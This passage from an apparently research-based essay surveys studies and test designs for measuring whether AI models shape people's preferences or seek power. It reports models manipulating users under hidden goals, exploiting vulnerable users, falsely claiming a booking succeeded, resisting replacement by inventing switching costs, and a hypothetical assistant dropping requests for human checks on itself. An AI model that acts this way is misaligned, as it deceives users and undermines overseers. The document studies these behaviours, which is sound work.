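Carroll and colleagues call using people's initial preferences as a baseline "very crude", because it treats all change as suspect, including ordinary learning. A system that tried only to score well on this measure would keep people's preferences from changing. Their ideal baseline is how someone's preferences would develop if they could see all the available content and had full control over the process. This is close to what Lukes meant by real interests, but nobody can collect data on people in that position.

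As a practical substitute, Carroll and colleagues use the preferences that people would develop if the feed were random. This removes the recommender's choices, but a random feed still influences people, because if most of the available videos are about celebrities, most of the feed will be too. They also accept that any list of "safe" shifts will be incomplete, so their method will flag some harmless systems. A random baseline is even harder to construct for a language model, because there is no fixed stock of replies about human checks from which to draw one at random.

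Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. A recommender that had learned to maximize long-term engagement scored 7.49 when its items were valued by the preferences users ended up with, but −0.08 by their initial preferences and −1.09 by the preferences they would have formed with a random feed. The simulated users liked the items only because the system had changed their preferences. With a penalty for such shifts, the three scores were 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57, so engagement fell by much less than the other two measures rose.

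This is a good demonstration of how to do the calculation, but it isn't evidence that real recommenders behave this way, because the simulated users tended to drift toward convenient tastes and the researchers had made some tastes more profitable than others.

### Gemini against a set of cards

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments in which Google DeepMind tested its model Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 participants. There was one experiment for each combination of subject (public policy, finance or health) and country (the UK, the US or India).

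Participants gave their position on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and gave their position again. About a third of them talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as turning them against a policy, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. Akbulut and colleagues call this explicit steering. Another third talked to a model with the same kind of hidden goal but with instructions not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. The rest read information cards. Participants could then act on their views, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. (The charities, funds and supplements were all fictitious, as participants learned afterward.)

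The results are odds ratios. In the public policy experiments, 508 people initially opposed the position of the model without explicit steering. Of these, 232 crossed the midpoint to its side and 276 didn't, so the odds of crossing were 232/276, or 0.84. Among people who read cards, 174 crossed and 379 didn't, for odds of 0.46. The odds ratio is therefore 1.83, where 1 would mean that the model did no better than the cards. In percentages, 46% of the model group crossed, compared with 31% of the card group.

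Each cell gives the ratio with explicit steering and then without it:

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed to the other side | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Existing view grew much stronger | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Signed a petition or asked for advice | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Committed money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

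The model changed people's stated views more than their actions. The ratios for donations in public policy, requests for advice in finance and every action in health are small enough to be due to chance. Results also varied by country, especially between India and the other two, so a test in one country does not reliably predict results in another.

The health results are less reassuring than they look, because here too the model was compared with cards that argued for a particular option, just as it did. The health cards presented their arguments as reviews from focus groups, and 46 percent of the people who had started on the other side switched after reading them. The model without explicit steering persuaded 41 percent to switch. Its ratio of 0.79 therefore means that it persuaded people about as well as the cards, or slightly less well, not that it had no influence.

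Akbulut and colleagues also counted eight manipulative tactics in the public policy conversations, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. With explicit steering, 30.3 percent of the model's responses contained at least one tactic, compared with 8.8 percent without it. Yet the steered and unsteered versions didn't differ significantly in how many people they persuaded. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, while maligning some other group and casting doubt on people's sources of information were associated with more. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear mainly with people who were already resisting.

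So counting tactics can't replace measuring people. The count is also hard to get right. The language model that did the counting agreed with experts on about 95 percent of clear examples, but with human raters on only 57 percent of a deliberately difficult set. There are also tactics besides these eight. A reply that truthfully states what a human check costs, but leaves out the errors that checks catch, would use none of the eight.

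In both versions the researchers gave the model its goal, so the experiments mostly measure capability. Akbulut and colleagues came closest to testing the model's unprompted propensity to use the tactics when they asked it only to help simulated participants reach a decision. In that test, 1.9 percent of its responses contained one of the tactics.

The finance experiments tested for changes in belief, since they asked which investment would earn the most. If people shift toward a fast supplement with side effects over a gentler, slower one, they may have come to care less about side effects, which would be a change in values. But they may also have come to believe that the side effects are rare, and a single preference score can't distinguish between these explanations.

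### Trials of political persuasion

In December 2025, *Nature* and *Science* published two sets of trials in which chatbots tried to change people's political views.

The trial in *Nature*, by David Rand and colleagues, took place before the 2024 US presidential election. It had 2,306 participants, according to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Each said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the two. According to Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale. This is roughly four times the average effect of the political advertisements researchers tested in 2016 and 2020. In Canada and Poland the shifts were about 10 points.

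Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that many participants were still persuaded a month later. The chatbots were less persuasive when they couldn't use evidence. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. Participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, which an ordinary user of an assistant might not know. They had also agreed to sit through the conversation, which most voters wouldn't do.

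The trials in *Science* were much larger. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue before and after, and the effect is the difference from a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

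Models persuaded people mostly by giving them information. A model told to supply facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring arguments to the individual never added more than 1 point. Moral reframing, which ties a position to values the listener already holds, worked less well than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

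When told to emphasize information, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. But the errors don't seem to have made it more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims and persuaded people no better. They estimate that a system combining the most effective features would move people 15.9 points on average, or 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start, and that about 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

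These were models from 2025 and earlier. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares newer AI systems with elite debaters, including four world champions, and the AI was more persuasive. This leaves little doubt that current systems can change people's stated opinions.

The trials measured only how far people agreed with a statement, so they can't show whether people's values changed or only their beliefs about what a policy would do. If facts were what mostly persuaded them, the change was probably in their beliefs, and they supported or opposed the policy accordingly. A voter who learns that a tax cut costs more than she thought may turn against it while caring about the same things as before.

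### An adviser with a hidden incentive

The political chatbots favored a side but were offered no reward for persuading people. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to giving an AI adviser a stake in the user's choice. The study randomly assigned 233 people to one of three versions of GPT-4o. A neutral version was instructed to serve the user. A manipulative version was told it would earn 100 points if the user chose one particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option and nothing for the best one. A third version had the same rewards plus a list of psychological tactics.

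Each participant worked through three situations, either purchases (such as a fitness tracker) or emotional problems (such as a quarrel with a close friend). Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated all four on a 10-point scale, talked to the adviser for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

In the emotional situations, people switched to a harmful option in about 42 percent of cases with either manipulative version and in 13 percent with the neutral one. With purchases, the figure was about 60 percent for both manipulative versions. For the neutral version, the paper's abstract gives 35.8 percent and its results section 28.3 percent, so manipulation raised the rate by somewhere between 25 and 35 percentage points. A hidden goal alone produced almost the same rates as a hidden goal with a list of tactics.

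Few participants noticed the manipulation. Between 76 and 87 percent rated the manipulative advisers as helpful. When participants described the experience in their own words, few mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. Among those who discussed purchases, 13 percent did so with the simpler manipulative adviser and 29 percent with the one that had the list of tactics. In the emotional situations, fewer than 10 percent did so with either adviser. This fits Lukes's view that power is most effective when people don't see it.

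But the participants were choosing for an imaginary person with a preset budget and needs. Picking an overpriced fitness tracker for that person shows that the adviser changed the participant's choice, perhaps by changing a belief about the product, but not that the participant came to want expensive gadgets. The researchers also gave the adviser its incentive, so the experiment didn't test whether a model would act on one of its own.

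### Ratings of 1.5 million conversations

Experiments are short and artificial. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead analyzed 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They used software that let them do this without reading users' messages.

Because a transcript seldom reveals what someone truly values, they mostly rated disempowerment potential, meaning how far a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, whether or not it did. One Claude model discarded conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. A stronger one rated the others as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales:

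- Reality distortion: a severe case is one in which Claude confirms a delusion, such as a government plot against the user.
- Value judgment distortion: in a severe case, the user systematically leaves moral judgments to Claude.
- Action distortion: in a severe case, the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life.

More than 95 percent of the ratings fell within one level of a human rater's.

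Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day at a volume of a hundred million daily conversations. Moderate and severe cases of any kind were most common in conversations about personal matters, appearing in about 8 percent of those on relationships and lifestyle but less than 1 percent of those on software.

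Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actualized distortion, their term for distortion that had actually happened. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations. In some of these, users had ended relationships or canceled subscriptions because of a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. Distorted actions appeared in 0.018 percent of conversations, typically when someone had sent a message Claude had written and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". They detected no actualized distortion of values.

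In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those with actualized distortion of beliefs. This second set did contain some conversations with actualized distortion of values, which users liked less than average. Sharma and colleagues attribute the low ratings to regret, which was often the sign used to identify these cases.

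### What a null result on values can mean

The December sample would show the same null result whether Claude left people's values unchanged or changed them through the third face of power. The method relies on users noticing a change, and people who have fully taken on a new value complain no more than people whose values never changed.

How informative the null result is depends on how often affected users would speak up. Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 distorted the user's values, so that the sample contained about 150 such conversations. If half of those users said so in the same chat, the chance of finding no such reports would be practically zero, and the null result would be strong evidence that the true rate is lower. If only 1 in 1,000 said so, the chance of finding none would be 0.999¹⁵⁰, or about 86 percent, compared with 100 percent if there were no distortion at all. Someone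 who had thought distortion at this rate and no distortion equally likely should then lower the probability of distortion only from 50 to 46 percent.

Nobody knows the real figure. The measured figure may well be too low, because the method covers one conversation at a time, and a person who comes to regret a change a year later is unlikely to return to the same chat to say so. Sharma and colleagues make a similar point and don't treat the null result as evidence of absence.

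The high approval ratings are just as ambiguous. People might approve because the assistant has shaped what they want, or simply because they like it when someone agrees with them or makes a decision for them. Approval is therefore weak evidence that all is well.

### Signs a tester can look for

None of these studies compared people's values with a baseline:

| Study | What it measured | Baseline |
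|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | Simulated tastes | Initial tastes, or a random feed |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Beliefs, and choices with small sums at stake | One-sided cards |
| Rand and colleagues, in *Nature* | Preference between two candidates | Participants' earlier ratings |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Agreement with political statements | No persuasive conversation |
| Sabour and colleagues | Choices for an imaginary person | A neutral adviser |
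| Sharma and colleagues | Signs of distorted beliefs, value judgments and actions | None |

To study values, a tester could start with questions that hold the facts fixed, such as the one about the longest acceptable delay, and then look for persistence, reversal, regret and a common direction.

Tests should measure how long a change in preferences lasts, since a change that is gone by the next morning gives nobody much power. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again after a month and found that 36 to 42 percent of the original effect remained. Persistence matters more when people consult an assistant repeatedly, because the shifts can accumulate. If each monthly conversation moved a resident 10 points and 40 percent of the total shift remained the next month, the shift would build up to 10/(1 − 0.4), or nearly 17 points. Later conversations would probably have less effect,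 though growing reliance on the assistant might increase it. Persistence doesn't distinguish shaping from learning, since people also remember what they learn.

*Reversal on disclosure.* The tester tells people what the assistant left out and what it had to gain, and sees whether they change back. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT, arguing for economists' consensus views, persuaded people less when they had first heard that it was politically biased. Because that warning came before the conversation, people could discount each argument as they read it. Someone who learns of the bias a year later may have forgotten the arguments and kept the conclusion. A tester should compare people who hear about the assistant's interest beforehand, afterward or not at all. If a warning works only beforehand, a council can't rely on later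 disclosure to undo the assistant's influence.

Regret is fairly strong evidence of preference shaping, but people whose preferences have changed most completely feel none. A tester can partly get around this by asking residents at the start what would justify giving up the check. One might say she would drop it if it delayed replies by more than three days. If she opposes the check a year later and the delay is still one day, she has changed her mind for a reason other than the one she gave. It could still be a good reason that she hadn't thought of, so the tester should ask her what it was.

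Much of the distortion in the Claude conversations came from flattery. Users brought a belief, Claude endorsed it, and they built on it. Flattery pushes people further in the direction they were already going. Suppose half of a town's residents rate the clerk's check at 40 and half at 60. A flattering assistant might move them to 30 and 70, which leaves the average at 50. An assistant that disparages human checks might move both groups in the same direction, to 35 and 55, which lowers the average to 45. A tester should report both the average and the spread. A shift in the average is more worrying if it favors the assistant, and more worrying still if it doesn't appear when the same assistant discusses checks on another company's system.

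People's preferences can also shift in the same direction for an innocent reason. If the assistant tells everyone the truth about a dangerous road, they will all come to want it repaired. The signs are most informative in combination. A lasting shift in one direction that benefits the assistant, and that shrinks when people learn what the assistant left out, would be hard to explain as ordinary learning.

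### How many people a test needs

A small average shift can decide a close vote. Suppose ratings of the check follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 points, and everyone above 50 votes for it. If the average falls from 51 to 49, the yes vote drops from 51.6 to 48.4 percent.

To detect a shift of δ points between two groups when ratings have a standard deviation of σ, each group needs about

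n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

people, by the same standards as in the planted-issue test. For a 2-point shift with a standard deviation of 25, this is 2 × 7.84 × 625 / 4, or 2,450 people in each group. Halving the shift quadruples the number:

| Average shift | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 98 |
| 5 points | 392 |
| 2 points | 2,450 |
| 1 point | 9,800 |

Measuring people beforehand makes a much smaller sample sufficient. If their earlier and later ratings correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the earlier ones removes 64 percent of the variance in the later ones, and about 880 people per group are enough to detect a 2-point difference between groups.

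Other requirements raise the number of people needed again. If only 40 percent of a 2-point shift lasts a month, the tester has to detect a shift of 0.8 points, which takes about 15,300 people per group without the adjustment. Testing whether the assistant pushes harder when it has a stake takes four groups, because the tester has to compare the shift with a stake to the shift without one. Detecting a 2-point difference between those shifts takes 4,900 people per group, or 19,600 in all. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited far more people than this, so such a test is possible, but their participants each had one short conversation, and a test of values would have to keep its volunteers for months.

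### Slow change and missing comparison groups

Changes that take years would be hard to measure even in a very large trial. Developers may replace a model several times before the trial ends, so the result would describe a mixture of systems, most of them obsolete. Volunteers also drop out, and those who stay may be the ones who like the assistant most. Akbulut and colleagues kept the stakes small because they could not ethically justify causing participants real harm, and spending years trying to change what volunteers care about would be even harder to justify. Researchers will mostly have to study slow changes by observing ordinary use.

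Tests for preference shaping need a comparison group of people who haven't used the system, and such people are getting harder to find. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and that AI writes a growing share of social media posts. People who never use an assistant still read those posts and talk to neighbors who do. If the assistant shifts its users' preferences by 4 points and the comparison group's by 2, a study will measure an effect of only 2 points, and if it shifts both groups equally, the study will detect no effect, however large the shift.

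A staggered introduction would help for a while. If a company planned to supply its assistant to 150 towns, it could pick half of them at random to start a year early, and researchers could survey all 150. Because people in the same town tend to resemble each other, such a study needs more people than one that randomizes individuals. With 100 residents surveyed per town and a correlation of 0.02 between residents of the same town, it needs about 3 times as many (1 + 99 × 0.02). Detecting a 2-point shift would take some 7,300 people in each half, or 73 towns.

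After that year, the late towns also have the assistant, so they can no longer serve as a comparison group. Researchers can only compare residents' later answers with those the same residents gave before the assistant arrived, a baseline that Carroll and colleagues called crude. This is possible only if the council surveyed residents before installing the assistant.

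## When influence counts as power-seeking

Suppose the council did survey its residents before installing the assistant, and their support for having a clerk check its replies then fell 12 points further than in similar towns without an assistant. The assistant has probably changed what they want. The survey results would look the same whether it did so because unchecked replies give it more say in the town's affairs or because it learned to write from brochures that praise automation.

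### Effect, gain and motive

A test can support three different claims about the assistant:

- Effect: its behavior changes what people decide, discuss or want.
- Gain: this change adds to its later influence.
- Motive: it behaves this way because of the gain.

Comparisons with a silent, absent or disinterested assistant give evidence of an effect. To show that the assistant gained power, the tester has to follow the council afterward. For example, the tester could run a simulated council for 20 more meetings from two starting points, one where it adopted the check and one where the item never reached the agenda. If the assistant's recommendation later raises a proposal's chance of passing by 0.10 in the first case and 0.20 in the second, the omission has doubled the assistant's influence. Many effects bring no such gain. An assistant that makes residents want longer library hours, for instance,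 has shaped a preference without gaining power.

An effect and a gain together don't establish a motive, since the assistant could misfile the letters by accident and benefit from the mistake. It could also drop the letters with the motive of avoiding the check, but gain nothing because a council member has already read them.

Some tests of power-seeking don't require a motive. Azarm and colleagues had their judges flag any action that went beyond the task, whether or not the model's written reasoning expressed an intention. This works reasonably well when a model copies a password, because a tester can say what access the task needed. It works badly for influence, because every agenda leaves something out and every good briefing changes someone's mind. Without some evidence of motive, a tester would have to flag nearly all advice.

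Huang and colleagues look for two motives. They use multiple-choice questions with no task attached to measure whether a model prefers power for its own sake, and a simulated job to measure whether it pursues power as a means of finishing the work. An assistant that wanted to avoid the check only to answer letters faster would have the second motive.

### Motive without mind-reading

A tester can define motive by behavior, without deciding whether a machine has a mind. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes, roughly, that an agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing the same outcome under some other action would make that other action just as good for the agent.

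In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have left the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knew that he would, because he would still have lit the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. The definition also covers steps toward a goal. The coffee-fetching robot intends to stay on, because it wouldn't resist being switched off if it were sure to stay on anyway.

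People often act for several reasons at once. In another example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to get a tax deduction, and no single benefit would be enough. If she were guaranteed the deduction alone, she would still want to give. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed together, would make the alternative just as good. A tester who removes one possible reason and sees no change can't rule that reason out.

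The behavioral definition matches the agent's own goal only if the agent adapts well when circumstances change. A language model may overlook the guarantee or continue out of habit, and would then seem to have no motive.

Asking the model for its reasons is easier but less reliable. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave their trained models a private scratchpad. Some entries were consistent with deliberate manipulation, but mostly training had distorted the models' reasoning to justify whatever behavior it rewarded.

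### Swapping who benefits

As in the planted-issue test, a tester can look for a motive by changing who gains from an answer while keeping the user's question and interests the same. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) reports several such experiments. In one, a user with an interesting job at one company had a better-paid but duller offer from another, and asked only for research papers on how much interesting work matters. When the offer came from Anthropic, 50 percent of the answers from Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on how employees can reshape dull jobs. The share was 15 percent when the user would be leaving Anthropic. The model also described the paper in terms more favorable to switching jobs when Anthropic had made the offer.

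This is close to agenda control, since the user sees only the papers the model picked. Because each paper is real and relevant, the bias appears only when someone compares many answers. All the Claude models tested leaned toward Anthropic in this experiment, while OpenAI's models showed no bias and Google's leaned slightly against Google.

The swap must leave the correct answer unchanged. Betley and colleagues also had users ask how likely the AI bubble was to burst, after mentioning that they might invest in a particular company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, but a model might reasonably take the question to be partly about that company's prospects. A second version avoided this problem by asking whether *any* company would reach human-level AI with language models, and naming one company only as a tag in a quoted tweet. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still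 leaned toward Anthropic.

A model can prefer an outcome without seeking power. In another experiment, users asked for estimates of odd quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and said that they would donate to a good cause if the answer fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. An unbiased model's estimates would fall on the good side half the time. Those from Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90 percent of the time, and those from GPT-5.6 about 58 percent. The models gained nothing by this. The bias was about as strong when the answer only determined whether the user and a friend had to run 200 meters naked. So if an assistant favors some item on the agenda, a tester needs to show that the favored outcome would increase the assistant's influence before calling the behavior power-seeking.

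*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the case of a model protecting its role. The researchers asked each of 23 models twice whether to replace a software system with one that scored slightly better, first with the model playing the system in use and then with it playing the proposed replacement. They counted how often the model recommended keeping the old system in the first role and replacing it in the second. Thirteen models did this in more than 40 percent of scenarios, and rates across all 23 ranged from 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 percent for Grok 4 Fast. When the upgrade was small, many models invented switching costs while playing the old system and dismissed the same costs while playing the new one.

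A neutral version, in which the model compared two systems that were not itself, helped locate the bias. The replacement's recommendations usually matched the neutral ones, but in the models with the highest rates, the old system's recommendations differed from them.

But the prompts also assigned the model a side, and it may have argued for that side as a lawyer would. Migliarini and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't reveal motives. A low rate doesn't necessarily show good judgment, either. In their trials with real model names and published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced 51 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the rival, and some of the rivals had lower scores than it did.

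It's also unclear what a model treats as itself. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, had models pair names with good and bad words. Through a channel where GPT-4o seemed unable to identify itself, it favored "GPT" over "Gemini" in 53 percent of pairings, about what chance would give. The figure was 94 percent after one line telling it that it was ChatGPT, and 0.2 percent after a line telling it that it was Gemini. Mentioning the name doesn't explain this, since "You are not ChatGPT" did not produce the same preference. Role-play is harder to rule out, although Gemini's bias didn't change when the researchers also told it to be neutral.

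If one sentence can transfer a model's preference to a rival, the preference is hard to see as a lasting plan to gather influence. But a company usually puts such an identity line at the start of every conversation, so the bias could be as steady as if the model had a fixed identity. A tester should therefore use the same identity line as the council's assistant.

### Taking away the payoff

Ward and colleagues' definition suggests a second design, in which the tester guarantees the outcome the assistant may be seeking and sees whether the behavior stops. Suppose the planted letters ask for a clerk's check, and the assistant lists the request on 80 percent of agendas when the check would apply to its own replies and 90 percent when it would apply to another company's. The tester now adds a notice that the county has already forbidden such checks. If the assistant was leaving out the request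 to prevent a check, it no longer has a reason to.

An honest clerk might also drop an item that the council can't act on, so the tester should add the notice for both systems and look at the gap between them. If listing falls to 60 percent for both, the 10-point gap has closed, which is evidence that the assistant had been trying to prevent the check on itself. The tester would need about 570 trials in each of the four groups to have a good chance of detecting this change by the usual standards.

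Even then, the assistant may have wanted to prevent the check for a reason unrelated to influence, such as sparing the clerk work it considers pointless. The tester can examine this by leaving the check possible but saying that the assistant's contract ends before the check would begin. The clerk would still face the extra work under the next system, but the assistant would have no later influence to protect. If the assistant now lists the check as often as any other item, the prospect of staying in place was probably part of its reason for leaving the check out earlier.

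A tester can also give a model something to gain from power, as Azarm and colleagues did by including a threat of termination in their benchmark. They found no sign that their models sought power in order to survive. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that agents broke rules more often when doing so was more useful for the task, but they also found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users.

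An older version of this design changes the training instead of the instructions. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied programs that could improve their scores by changing the people or data they were predicting. A news recommender, for example, can predict clicks better by driving away readers whose tastes are hard to predict. The researchers tried rotating the programs among copies of the environment, so that a program that changed one copy would soon be moved to another and couldn't benefit.

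This worked in their simplest tests but not in a simulated news recommender. It would also be hard to apply to the assistant. The developer could move it to a new town every month, but if every town uses the same model, another copy would replace it, and a system that treated copies as itself would still gain.

### Comparing training rewards

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behavior present if the behavior would raise the program's score, revealed if the program would learn the behavior with enough ability and practice, and pursued if the program does it. Finding that an assistant would benefit from building reliance, as in Oberman's model, therefore shows only that an incentive is present.

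Krueger and colleagues built very simple environments to find out which ways of training reveal an incentive. In one, a program predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction is zero for both. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other easier to predict in the next round. Programs trained in the ordinary way did not learn to exploit this. When the researchers added an outer process that regularly replaced the worst-scoring programs with copies of the best, some learned to make a bad prediction now for an easier task later. The measure of success was the same in both cases. A developer could therefore create a motive without changing the goal, by changing how it selects among versions of a model.

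Williams and colleagues studied this question in language models by training a small one, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on approval from simulated users. In a setting where the booking tool failed, the model learned to claim that it had booked the trip or to talk the user out of traveling. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage harmful habits in users who would reward this, even when they were only 2 percent of all users, while giving the others sound advice. The trained models often scored no worse on standard tests for flattery and toxicity than before training.

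Talking someone out of a trip changes what they want, but the model gained approval by doing it, not power. The experiment is stronger evidence that training can produce targeted influence than that it produces a wish for more influence.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) trained 11 small models in three settings adapted from this work. Half of the simulated users were vulnerable, meaning that they rewarded harmful answers, and the other half did not. In the therapy setting, larger models exploited the vulnerable users less (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation), often because they had found harmless ways to please them. When users asked a general chatbot whether to try something harmful, larger models exploited them more (+0.81). Manipulation is therefore not inevitable even when it would earn a reward,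 and a result from one setting may be reversed in another. The models' earlier scores on the MACHIAVELLI games barely predicted exploitation in either setting.

A developer could train two copies of the council's assistant on the same letters, rewarding one for residents' approval as soon as they read a reply and the other only if the reply proved correct a month later. If only the first copy learned to disparage human checks, the reward for approval would be the likely cause. The developer could then train a third copy that also earned points for each additional task the council gave it. A further increase in disparagement would be much better evidence that the model had learned to pursue influence. An outside tester can't make these comparisons without access to the training.

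### Who can hold power

Asking whether the assistant seeks power assumes that an AI system can have power, which Lukes doubts. In the 2025 preface in Circus Bazaar, he says that we hold the powerful responsible and assume that their power advances their interests, and he thinks neither idea applies to an algorithm. He also cites an argument that large AI models are a social technology, like libraries or markets, which organizes what people have produced and doesn't develop goals of its own. He adds that these models lack the capacity for independent moral judgment. On his view, a tester who finds the assistant steering the council should look for the people whose interests this serves.

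The philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) agrees that agents hold power but is more willing to count machines as agents. His *Automatic Authorities* is mainly about companies and governments that use AI to affect people's lives, limit their options or influence their beliefs and desires. But Lazar also gives three rough conditions under which a system itself very likely has power over someone: it can substantially affect them, it could have done otherwise, and no other agent effectively controls it. A program that applies fixed rules fails the third condition, so its operator has the power. He thinks chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude fairly clearly exercise power over their users.

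Lazar's third condition is the most useful for testers because they can verify it. They can ask the developer to stop the assistant from slanting its replies about human checks and see whether the slant disappears. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) also considers who is in control. It put 220 contested questions to six models, all of which could argue either side almost equally well when asked. The study treats the developer as in control when a model still steers its advice toward its own opinion whatever the user thinks, and the user as in control when the model adopts the user's opinion. Treating the developer as in control is reasonable if the developer chose the model's opinion, but it's less clear that anyone is in control if the opinion came from training that nobody examined.

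Two works from 2026 go further than Lazar. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) treat some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and businesses, though not as persons. Their reason is that AI systems already screen job applicants and decide on loans with little human involvement, while the law treats them as products or platforms and so doesn't account for how much they decide. This is a good reason to measure such effects, but a loan-scoring program could fit the description without seeking anything. Calling the program an actor may also make it easier for the bank to avoid blame.

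The other, *From apocalyptic dystopia to banal reality* (2026), published in the journal *Thesis Eleven*, separates power-seeking from predictions of catastrophe. It follows the sociologist Bruno Latour, who described objects as participants in social life because they allow, encourage or prevent what people do. The article argues that non-human things can also seek power, in the sense of pursuing greater abilities or more control over others, and applies this idea to ordinary chatbots. A researcher could use it to study how a chatbot spreads from one office task to the next and what part its makers, buyers and users play. But "seek" in this sense no longer distinguishes an assistant that hides letters to keep its job from one that is merely popular.

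Other writers think power needs no holder. In 1992 the political theorist Peter Digeser used the name "fourth face" for an idea he found in Foucault, that power also makes people into certain kinds of subject, such as the good pupil or the responsible patient, without anyone having to wield it. Clarissa Hayward, who compared the two schools, similarly describes power as the laws, norms and identities that limit what everyone can do, including those who seem to be in charge. In the town, for example, residents and staff may all have come to see good service as fast service. An assistant that writes quick replies fits this standard, and a slow check looks like a failure before anyone has argued against it.

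A test of the model alone can't detect this kind of power. The tester could instead keep the council's procedures and replace the assistant with another company's system or a clerk. If residents still come to dislike checks, the procedures and expectations are probably responsible. Lazar accepts that social structures help determine who has power over whom, but he thinks other concepts can describe the structures' own effects on people. His usage is more convenient for a tester who has to say which component to change.

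Tumin and Edelmann (2025), in *The Age of Pre-emptive Power*, use "fourth face" differently. They argue that AI systems can forecast what will happen and act before anyone faces a decision, for instance by determining which patients a doctor's screen marks as high-risk. They attribute this power to the whole arrangement of data, software, staff and rules. Much of it looks like agenda control, only earlier and faster. They offer concepts and examples but no measurements. Their advice is still useful. Besides asking who decided, they would ask who set the system's objectives, chose its data, fixed the thresholds for action and designed the means of overriding it. In the town, the developer will have made some of these choices and the council others.

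### Three ways to lose the clerk's check

Suppose the assistant lists ordinary complaints on 90 percent of agendas but requests for a check on its replies on only 80 percent. This could have happened in at least three ways:

- Skewed data: the developer trained it on minutes from towns that rarely discussed checks on software.
- A hidden instruction: the developer told it to play down requests for human review of the company's products.
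- Its own role: it tries to keep a check from reducing its influence.

In an idealized test, the three explanations predict different listing rates:

| What the letters or notes say | Skewed data | Hidden instruction | Own role |
|---|---|---|---|
| The check applies to the assistant | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| It applies to a rival company's system | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| It applies to another of the developer's systems | 80% | 80% | 90% |
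| It applies to the assistant, without the instruction | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| It applies to the assistant, whose contract is ending | 80% | 80% | 90% |

If the cause is skewed data, the assistant has an effect and may gain from it, but has no motive. On Lazar's conditions it may still have power, since nobody is steering it. The developer should correct the data, and the council should search the letters for other subjects treated the same way. If the developer skewed the data on purpose, it was seeking power, and this could be learned only from the training records or the people involved.

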